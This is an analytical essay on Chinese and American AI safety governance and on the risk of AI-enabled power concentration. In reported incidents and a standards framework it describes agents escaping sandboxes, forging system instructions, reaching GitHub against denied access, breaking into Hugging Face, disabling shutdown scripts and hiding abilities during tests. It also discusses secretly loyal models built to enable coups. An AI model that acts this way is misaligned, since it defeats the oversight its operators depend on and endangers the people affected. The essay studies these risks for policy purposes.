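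Chinese developers describe similar behaviour in their technical papers. DeepSeek reported that a model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company had denied it access. In September, Alibaba compared its own Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox. Alibaba competes with Z.ai and didn't measure whether the attempts worked.

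Colville found no evidence that a Chinese model had broken out of a properly configured sandbox. But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Both accounts could be right if that sandbox had a flaw.

### How seriously the governments take it

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

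People disagree about how much the *Qiushi* article matters. A sceptic can read it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Its key phrase is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The sceptical reading seems safer for now, because an article in *Qiushi* makes the subject respectable for officials to discuss but doesn't commit any ministry to act.

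Another article appeared on 30 September in a newspaper that the Central Party School publishes for officials. In it, Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute under the Beijing city government, argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable, and warned of a disaster comparable to Chernobyl.

Other Chinese officials and institutions have different priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. When the state security minister, Chen Yixin, set out the dangers of AI in September, he put hostile propaganda first. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he viewed the risks mainly in terms of political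 control and foreign threats.

American politicians disagree more openly. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in September President Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and promised that the United States would stay ahead of China. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that in the same month Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. So Chinese official publications now describe the danger more plainly than the White House does, and the most prominent American warnings come from companies, their staff and the opposition.

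### Research and who pays for it

Chinese researchers are publishing more about the safety of frontier models. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, found that these researchers' monthly output of papers was roughly 60% higher in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). That is fast growth, but it doesn't measure the size of the field or the quality of its research.

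ChinaTalk argues that Chinese safety research lacks money more than interest. Its writer met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but found only a handful of jobs outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. One or two of China's 539 billionaires could pay for a sizeable field, but none has done so, which ChinaTalk attributes to the structure of Chinese philanthropy.

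Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the American total. Most Chinese donations go to established causes such as health and education, in line with the Charity Law of 2016, which places charity under the Party's leadership. Another law from that year requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public-security authorities. Foreign donors therefore can't easily make up the difference.

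ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, equal to about 0.04% to 0.11% of all American giving. If Chinese donors gave the same share of their total, the field would receive only about $9 million to $23 million a year. The comparison is rough, since some of the Western money isn't American, but it suggests that changing donors' minds about AI wouldn't be enough.

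The Chinese state funds most of the larger institutions that research AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, which has a dedicated safety programme, accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, but it also builds its own models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group that writes China's AI safety standards, so the lab's findings can feed directly into policy. But researchers in a state system have less freedom to pursue an idea before officials think it matters. This matters because much of what is now mainstream in AI safety sounded like science fiction in 2019.

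American safety research has its own problem with independence. ChinaTalk expects Western funding for it to pass $1 billion a year once AI companies go public. Much of that money would presumably come from people who got rich at the companies the researchers are supposed to check.

A shortage of Chinese safety researchers might not make Chinese models much less safe, because developers everywhere can read published papers. The shortage matters more when American companies keep their safety methods to themselves, and when someone in China needs to check whether a developer applied published methods properly.

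### Testing before release

Chinese law requires companies to register most new public-facing models with the government and get them through a series of tests before release, as Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI*. The United States has no federal equivalent. But China's AI rules mostly deal with political and social risks, such as fake videos of leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan, and harm to children, so a model could pose none of these risks and still deceive its developers.

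The checkpoint also seems not to cover models that a company uses only for its own research, even though an intelligence explosion would probably begin with such a model. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that the duties apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service.

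Other Chinese testing is voluntary or limited. A government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In February 2025, China also launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, found that this counterpart is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and isn't set up to test frontier models.

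American developers mostly decide for themselves what to test and how to act on the results. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns, as Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Reuters reported that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The results led OpenAI to give up a planned October launch, but OpenAI had set the standards itself, and it released a successor in November.

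Chinese developers sometimes take precautions too. Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. These steps limit misuse by customers, but they don't show how either company would react if its own tests found a deceptive model.

Testing before release may also come too late. Agents that OpenAI was still testing internally broke into Hugging Face, so even a perfect release test would not have prevented it.

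### Published safety frameworks

In the United States, companies usually write their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will look for and the precautions they will take if they find them. The most important Chinese framework comes from TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee issued the third version on 14 September 2026.

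Each version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* has described loss of control more concretely than the last. In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses reported events as examples. One model changed or disabled a shutdown script so that it could keep working. Others recognised that they were in a test and hid what they could do, and some broke out of isolation and entered real systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

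Much of the advice concerns agents. A company should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky operations, and cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure. These controls would help with an agent that oversteps its permissions, but much less with one that could get around the controls.

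The framework gives a serious account of deceptive AI, but it also has aims unrelated to losing control. TC260 calls innovation the first priority. It also classifies foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software, which is in effect an argument against American trade policy.

Companies don't have to follow any of it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, calls it a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies, which gives companies some reason to comply. The Carnegie Endowment examined the 2025 version and thought technical standards, and possibly regulations, might follow. TC260 has since published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

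American companies' frameworks are more specific about what a developer will do, but the developer can rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited this decision against the company in a November statement reported by The Next Web.

Chinese developers publish few safety results for individual models. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had results published at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests for a frontier text model that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

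The 3.6% figure probably makes current practice look worse than it is, because it counts every release equally and includes releases from a time when few models could have done much harm. Concordia counted developers instead and found that five of the ten leading ones had reported safety results alongside at least one release in the past year. Neither count has an American equivalent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but SemiAnalysis didn't calculate what share of all American releases those reports cover. The evidence suggests that the best American developers publish more about dangerous abilities than any Chinese developer, but it doesn't show that American companies in general publish safety results for more than 3.6% of their releases.

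### Binding law

Chinese law mostly regulates what AI services do to their users, while the newest American state laws regulate the companies that build the most capable models. The table lists the main rules. It draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for details of the New York and California laws, and on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the Illinois audits.

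| Rule | Whom or what it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Services open to the public in mainland China | Safety assessment and filing for some services, care with training data, control of content | In force since August 2023 |
| China: policy on AI agents | Developers of agents | Improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Issued May 2026 |
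| China: mandatory standard on agent safety | AI agents | Not yet settled | Drafting under way |
| California: SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
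| Illinois: SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits, from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The American laws address loss of control more directly, because a developer's duties don't depend on whether it offers a chatbot to the public. But the laws don't limit how much risk a model may pose. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

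China's May policy is the only rule in the table that is already in effect and deals directly with agents misbehaving. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls for users to keep the final decision. The mandatory standard could go further, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, thinks it would be the first of its kind in the world. But new AI provisions don't always add legal requirements. The AI section in China's revised Cybersecurity Law added none, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #23*.

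The Chinese government can also act without a detailed statute. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while regulators finished the rules. Officials were mainly worried about content then, but they could presumably use the same power against a model they thought was out of control. The US government has no general power to block risky training yet, though Amodei has proposed giving it one.

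### Incident reporting

China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal law that guarantees public disclosure either. American companies have still published accounts of several incidents, and Colville doubts that Chinese companies would do the same.

The Hugging Face case shows that the difference depends on whether victims can go public, as well as on company honesty. According to Singal, OpenAI didn't notice the break-in until Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face also told the public before OpenAI published its own account, and after that OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter secret. Colville argues that the public in China can't rely on hearing from the victim either, because the authorities receive the reports and can decide what to make public.

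There is some evidence of such control. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. The list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says future findings will go through state databases. Governments have good reasons to manage the disclosure of security flaws, so this is weak evidence about how China would handle an escaped agent.

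In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy, argues that Beijing would keep the details of a major incident secret, as it did with COVID-19. This forecast rests on only one precedent, though a worrying one. Other countries might have only days to protect themselves in a fast-moving AI accident, and a delay in telling them could matter more than the original fault.

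Chinese technical papers fill a little of the gap. DeepSeek is the most open about what goes wrong in training, while MiniMax has discussed reward hacking in mathematical proofs but not models trying to leave a sandbox. Z.ai and MiniMax also describe their safety work in their stock-market filings. Investors and journalists can compare these documents, but the companies choose which failures to include in most of them.

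### Outside scrutiny

METR has examined Anthropic's safety claims as well as its speed, and there is no known equivalent in China. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

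The review also shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review covers only one company, and its monitoring may well be better than the industry average, since Anthropic agreed to the review.

METR's access depends on the developer's consent. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators permanently inside laboratories, with the same access as employees. China hasn't proposed anything like this. Its regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of AI services offered to the public, which might reveal more than a voluntary review if the inspectors looked for deception, but they don't publish their findings.

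Concordia AI tests AI models as an outside evaluator. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its testing platform in July, so part of the rise might come from the new tests. Still, the findings are a warning from a group that knows Chinese developers well.

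### Freedom to speak

Employees of American developers criticise their industry in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that it and OpenAI were racing to build something that could destroy humanity. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts appear earlier, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was behaving irresponsibly.

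Speaking out can put a researcher's job at risk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", which the three dispute. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

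Colville reports that many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy, and there seems to be no well-known case of an employee resigning from a Chinese developer with a public warning about extinction. Staff may be afraid to speak, or they may not think the danger is near. They would also have few independent organisations to join after resigning. Zeng's article shows that a well-connected expert can make a strong case for caution in a Party newspaper. But it cites problems at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a Chinese employee who described similar problems at Alibaba would be taking a different kind of risk.

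### What open weights change

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which partly makes up for the missing scrutiny because anyone with enough hardware can test them without the developer's permission. When the American start-up Frontier Security gave Kimi K3 a sandbox that could reach a few selected websites, the model went straight to GitHub, a tendency its developer, Moonshot, had not mentioned. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

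Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine every parameter and still not know why the model behaved as it did. They also can't see the training data or any stronger model that the developer hasn't released.

The disadvantage is that nobody can recall an open model. Suppose a developer discovers six months after release that its model hides dangerous abilities during tests. The company could withdraw a closed model from every customer at once, but copies of an open one would keep running wherever people had saved them. TC260 notes in its framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't update every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders can't audit safeguards that one company designs and controls.

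A fault in one AI model can spread to models built on it. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are now built on Chinese models, according to Trivium China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it was released in March, turned out to use DeepSeek V3. A hidden fault in DeepSeek V3 could therefore affect Japanese software whose users had never heard of DeepSeek.

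Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a narrower question, which is who benefits if a developer releases a model that can both attack and defend computer systems. If the developer withholds it, others can still steal it, copy it or find a substitute. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate at which the group finds one. Commey's baseline rates, which are illustrative and not measured, are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. After two years the figures would be 15% and 25%. Releasing the model therefore gives new abilities to more of the defenders than of the sophisticated attackers.

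Casual attackers change the result because they have almost no other way to get such a model, so nearly all of them gain from its release. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many casual attackers there are and how much damage they do. Commey compares four policies, from tight control to almost unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

The calculation covers people who misuse AI. If the danger comes from the model itself, every organisation that runs a copy has to contain it, so the risk depends most on the least careful one. Today's open models are probably too weak to take over, for the same reason METR gave for Anthropic's models. The danger would grow if a developer published the weights of a much stronger model before anyone had a reliable way to check it.

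A leading Chinese developer that kept publishing its best models would also give away most of its lead, so it would have less time for the caution that the race models allow a leader. But it might stop publishing them, because open release helps a company attract users when it is behind and helps less once it has something rivals can't match. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that when Xi Jinping encouraged open source in July, he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. The standards body has begun drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models, and Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about openness altogether.

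### Country, position and type of company

Some of these Chinese practices probably exist because Chinese companies are behind in AI development. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Mint that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. Chan adds that Chinese companies think AI that rapidly improves itself is a long way off, because they have less compute and are progressing more slowly. If they caught up, they would see the same behaviour as the American laboratories and might worry as much.

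The American record supports this explanation. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he cited the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI improving itself without human help. His company had warned about AI for years, but only these developments persuaded him that the whole field should slow down. Qian also thinks Chinese researchers lack the American habit of studying AI's effects on society, and catching up wouldn't by itself create that habit.

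Other differences come from how China is governed, and would remain even if Chinese models were the best in the world. Laws on charities and foreign non-profits would keep independent Chinese safety groups small, victims of an incident would have trouble publicising it, and Beijing could still hold up a release. These differences are the most relevant to a Chinese lead in the 2030s or 2040s, although either country's laws can change a great deal by then.

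The type of company matters as well. DeepSeek and MiniMax work under the same government, yet DeepSeek reveals much more about its agents' misbehaviour. Large firms can afford safety work that small ones can't. ByteDance, for example, set up a new safety department in 2026. Z.ai has built one of the most capable open models in the world, but its 2025 revenue would put it below the threshold of New York's law even if it were American.

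There is fairly good evidence that outsiders learn more about failures at the leading American developers than at Chinese ones. This doesn't establish that Chinese models are more likely to escape control. The worst confirmed escape so far was American, but OpenAI had more capable agents, and the public might not know about a Chinese equivalent. The evidence also doesn't establish how carefully Chinese developers test in private, since a company that publishes nothing may still have tested its models carefully.

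Secrecy would matter most if a Chinese developer were in the lead. The Chinese government could probably halt a dangerous project faster than the US government, as long as it knew about the danger and believed it was real. Chinese companies have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but a model that was deceiving its developers might not cause an incident until it was too late. China has few independent researchers who could warn officials and little protection for company staff who might, so officials would depend heavily on what the company told them.

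## Who would hold power if AI stays under human control

If developers solve the safety problem and AI does what its owners want, the danger comes from the owners. Many people in American AI policy assume that an American owner would be better than a Chinese one, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) defends this view at length. Anthropic argues that democracies should stay ahead because the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. The company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the tighter export controls it recommends, so its argument needs checking.

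In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Its government can direct the companies that build the AI.
3. Within that state, one person or a small group holds the power.
4. Those people use AI to fix their own values in place for a very long time.
5. The world then loses much of what the future could have been worth.

Someone who was 80% confident in each of the five premises, given the ones before it, would be only about 33% confident in all five together. Even if all five hold for China, they are a reason to prefer an American lead only if they are less likely to hold for the United States.

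### Whether the leader would dominate

Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence is the main objection to the first premise. Political will matters too. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 despite having far better technology than the Taliban.

The country that builds AGI first may also lack a large enough lead to dominate others. In the LessWrong discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant argues that the realistic choice is between America having AGI with China 6 to 12 months behind and America having it with China 3 to 6 months behind, rather than between American and Chinese AGI. A lead of that size would have to grow enormously to allow domination, though an intelligence explosion might cause that growth.

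Anthropic expects a contest with no end point, in which the leader has more influence over rules and norms, so its argument doesn't rely on domination. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a stronger version of this belief, in which the winner's values spread around the world automatically. People who believe this see little need to ask how American values should guide American AI strategy. But a country that is behind can also spread its technology, as the wide use of Chinese open-weight models shows, and a country that buys foreign AI can still reject the seller's politics. This kind of influence matters, but it wouldn't give anyone control of the whole future.

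### Whether a government can direct its developers

The case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, showed how much pressure Beijing can apply. Meta bought Manus in 2025 for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, who live in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing and then told them they couldn't leave the country, according to the Financial Times, cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April the agency blocked the sale in a one-line statement, as Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports.

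Beijing may soon have more control over the models themselves. Under draft rules from October 2026, companies would need permission to export the weights or source code of certain advanced models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that one test would cover models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data". Running such a model on servers abroad would count as exporting it, though the rules would be looser for open-source technology.

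These powers can stop things, but telling a developer what to build is harder. The Party does have a channel for that. Its constitution calls for a cell in any organisation with three or more Party members, and many private companies have written the Party's role into their bylaws. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, has little doubt that the Party is in command, although its interests sometimes differ from the companies'.

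Anthropic and the US government are fighting in court over the limits of government power. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, which lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*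 (2026).

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, but neither ruling ordered it to drop its restrictions. So Washington can make refusal very expensive, but nobody has tested whether it could force a developer to obey. The Pentagon also needed the company. Segal notes that American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran when the designation came.

The second premise is therefore more secure for China than for America. This doesn't reflect entirely well on America, because if the government can't direct a company that has built superintelligence, a few unelected executives keep the power.

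### How a few people could seize a country

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and all of them can refuse. Anthropic fears that AI would remove this limit in China. It points to Xinjiang, where security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers couldn't manage alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies the same reasoning to every country, including established democracies. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

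The simplest route to a coup is to make AI systems openly loyal to one person. A president who is formally commander-in-chief could insist that military robots obey presidential orders, and the military could rush them into service during a crisis before anyone settled what they should do when an order is illegal. Robots that obeyed illegal orders would surround the legislature if told to, while human soldiers might refuse. The robots wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces didn't intervene.

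AI systems' loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems, and tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into the next. Years later, the army buys drones that run on descendants of those models. The drones pass the army's tests, then take orders from the company's head. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but according to Forethought, such deception was still basic and easy to discover as of April 2025.

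A small group with sole access to the best models might not need to place AI in the army. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one company might run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI as capable as a human worker, if the AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, making them equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. With that much labour, a group could hack the army's robots or secretly design and build its own. A foreign government could also try to hack the army's robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack on an automated army is especially attractive because the attacker can take control of the weapons as well as disable them.

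A leader could also dismantle a democracy gradually. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff, and a leader could use cheap AI to enforce every minor rule against opponents. If taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on citizens, the government would have less reason to keep citizens prosperous, a problem economists already see in countries that depend on oil revenue.

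Power might become concentrated without an identifiable coup. In a scenario that Rose Hadshar of Forethought discussed with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Americans keep voting and grow richer, and the candidate who offers the most material benefits wins. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets the threshold for an extreme risk at lasting and severe disempowerment of most people in the world, and this scenario could meet it without violence.

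All of this is speculation about much stronger AI, and the evidence from existing systems is more modest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces how six AI systems work in countries ranging from the United States to China. It found features that enable authoritarian use under different kinds of government, such as police access to administrative data and staff who ignore the procedures for human oversight. Centralised systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight, while in fragmented systems so many organisations shared responsibility that none was clearly accountable. The study is evidence against treating AI-enabled repression as a purely Chinese problem, though it doesn't show that the United States and China are equally repressive.

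### Checks on power in each country

| Possible check | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters choose a president every four years | No competitive national elections |
| Courts | Judges can rule against the government, as one did in the Anthropic case | Courts answer to the Party |
| Press and non-profits | Can investigate and publicise abuses | The Party controls the media and restricts independent groups |
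| Rivals inside the state | Congress, state governments, the other party | Senior officials, army commanders, factions within the Party |
| Several strong AI developers | Yes, mostly with closed models | Yes, mostly with open-weight models |

America has more of these checks, and they work best against a leader who grabs power openly and slowly. A participant in the LessWrong discussion especially values elections, because they would let Americans change course during the early years of AGI. That depends on how soon AI fully automates its own research. The US will hold no presidential election before then if it happens by the end of 2027, and five if it takes until 2045.

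China has weaker checks on its top leader. It abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and AI could replace the officials and commanders whose support a leader still needs. But China may be better protected against a company head who seeks power. Watson's *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI* describes keeping the Party in power as the leadership's top priority, so the leadership has a strong motive to look for AI that is secretly loyal to someone else. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, a company head will also find it harder to get exclusive access to them.

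All the checks in the table might fail if AI becomes powerful enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overturns any political or military authority.

Forethought thinks safeguards could reduce the risk to very low levels if governments and developers start early. It wants AI to refuse illegal orders, several independent suppliers to provide military systems, and contracts to limit what governments can do with AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard this is. The appeals court took seriously the worry that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation. The court also found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*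 (2026).

A model that refuses some orders could stop a president's coup. But if its maker can still alter it once the army depends on it, the maker could plant a secret loyalty. Independent auditors could help guard against this, although Forethought thinks they would need to see the training data, the code and ideally a full history of changes to it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that people in authority might remove safeguards that got in their way.

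### Whether values could be fixed for good

Past dictatorships have all ended, often because the ruler died or subordinates changed sides. Forethought thinks AI could keep coup leaders in power indefinitely, even without human supporters, by pursuing the leaders' goals far into the future.

How long that could last depends on how reliable the arrangement is. If a regime has a chance p of collapsing in each decade, the chance that it survives t decades is

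(1 − p)ᵗ.

If p is 1%, which would make the regime remarkably stable by historical standards, its chance of surviving 459 decades is just under 1%. If p is 0.01%, the chance is about 95%. So the fourth premise is plausible only if AI reduces the risk of collapse almost to zero and keeps it there. Nobody has evidence about whether AI could do this. But even a regime that eventually collapsed could do permanent damage by making irreversible decisions in its first century.

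Democracies could also use AI to make their current rules permanent. An AI that enforced the present US Constitution to the letter for thousands of years would preserve the document's flaws as well as its protections. The outcome might be better if the AI followed the spirit of its instructions and let people change their minds.

### What a future under Chinese dominance might be worth

One essayist, a non-American who supports the American side, tries to judge a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party mainly by the welfare of the people in it, and tentatively expects average welfare to be fairly high. Leaders who knew nobody could overthrow them might tolerate more protest and dissent, since they could stop a violent uprising without policing what people think. Superintelligence might also make central planning work almost as well as markets and help it avoid disasters like the Great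 Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions.

The first of these hopes is weak, as the essayist partly concedes, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure. The treatment of minorities is a more serious problem. The essayist argues that today's persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would count for little in a future with trillions of people, partly because China might by then have assimilated its minorities. On that reasoning, the problem ends once a people has disappeared. The essayist accepts that anyone who values diversity or rights for their own sake would judge this future much more harshly.

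Even judging by welfare alone, the essayist prefers an American lead, because a merely pleasant future could fall far short of the best one. Over the past few centuries, people have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. The essayist thinks most of this moral progress began in the West and that it depends on people being free to argue for strange ideas. A society that stopped having such arguments might never notice its worst mistakes. For example, if the future contained vast numbers of animals or conscious AI systems, a society's failure to care about them could outweigh everything it did well.

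This is the best reason to accept the fifth premise, but it supports an American lead less firmly than it might seem to. The evidence about where moral ideas come from is mostly the essayist's impression, and America has factory farms too. More importantly, the benefit comes from pluralism, which an American dictator would also destroy. If one person controlled the first superintelligence, that person's character would probably matter more than the country's traditions.

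### Replies based on the two countries' records

Defenders of China point first to how much its citizens' lives have improved. Within about thirty years, people who grew up in villages without electricity became software engineers, and it is hard to name a comparable improvement in American lives over the same period. Critics answer that China was recovering from terrible policies under Mao, and that Taiwan and South Korea also grew quickly under different systems. But recovery wasn't automatic, as Russia's experience after communism shows, so the Chinese government deserves considerable credit.

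Each government's past conduct is a poor guide to how it would treat people it no longer needed. China's leaders have relied on economic growth to maintain public support, and on workers to produce that growth. If AI did the work and robots kept order, the leaders would need workers and public support less, and so would have less reason to share the gains.

It isn't clear whether China or the United States would share the wealth from AGI more fairly. One participant in the LessWrong discussion expects China would, because American productivity has risen for decades while workers' wages have stagnated. Another replies that Xi Jinping has campaigned against inequality but also opposes "welfarism", his term for generous state benefits that might make people lazy. American voters who lost their jobs to AI could demand a guaranteed income, and politicians would have a reason to listen as long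 as elections still mattered.

The person who started that discussion is a citizen of neither country and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and Chinese citizens about 17%, so if either country dominated, most people would be foreigners with no vote. They could better predict how they would be treated from how that country's government has used power abroad than from how it treats its own citizens.

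The American record is much worse abroad than at home. The United States helped remove elected leaders in Iran, Guatemala and the Congo. In Indonesia, where it backed General Suharto's rise in the 1960s, the army and its allies killed an estimated 500,000 to a million supposed communists. China has intervened less in distant countries, but it has also had much less power to do so, and its conduct in Tibet and Xinjiang is a warning about how it treats people who don't want its rule. The American cases are mostly decades old, as is the Great Leap Forward, so we can't forecast either country's behavior directly from its worst acts.

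Some critics doubt that today's institutions would survive advanced AI in either country. America might become an oligarchy, or break up into groups that each use AI to live by their own rules. If so, comparing the two current governments would be little help in predicting the distant future.

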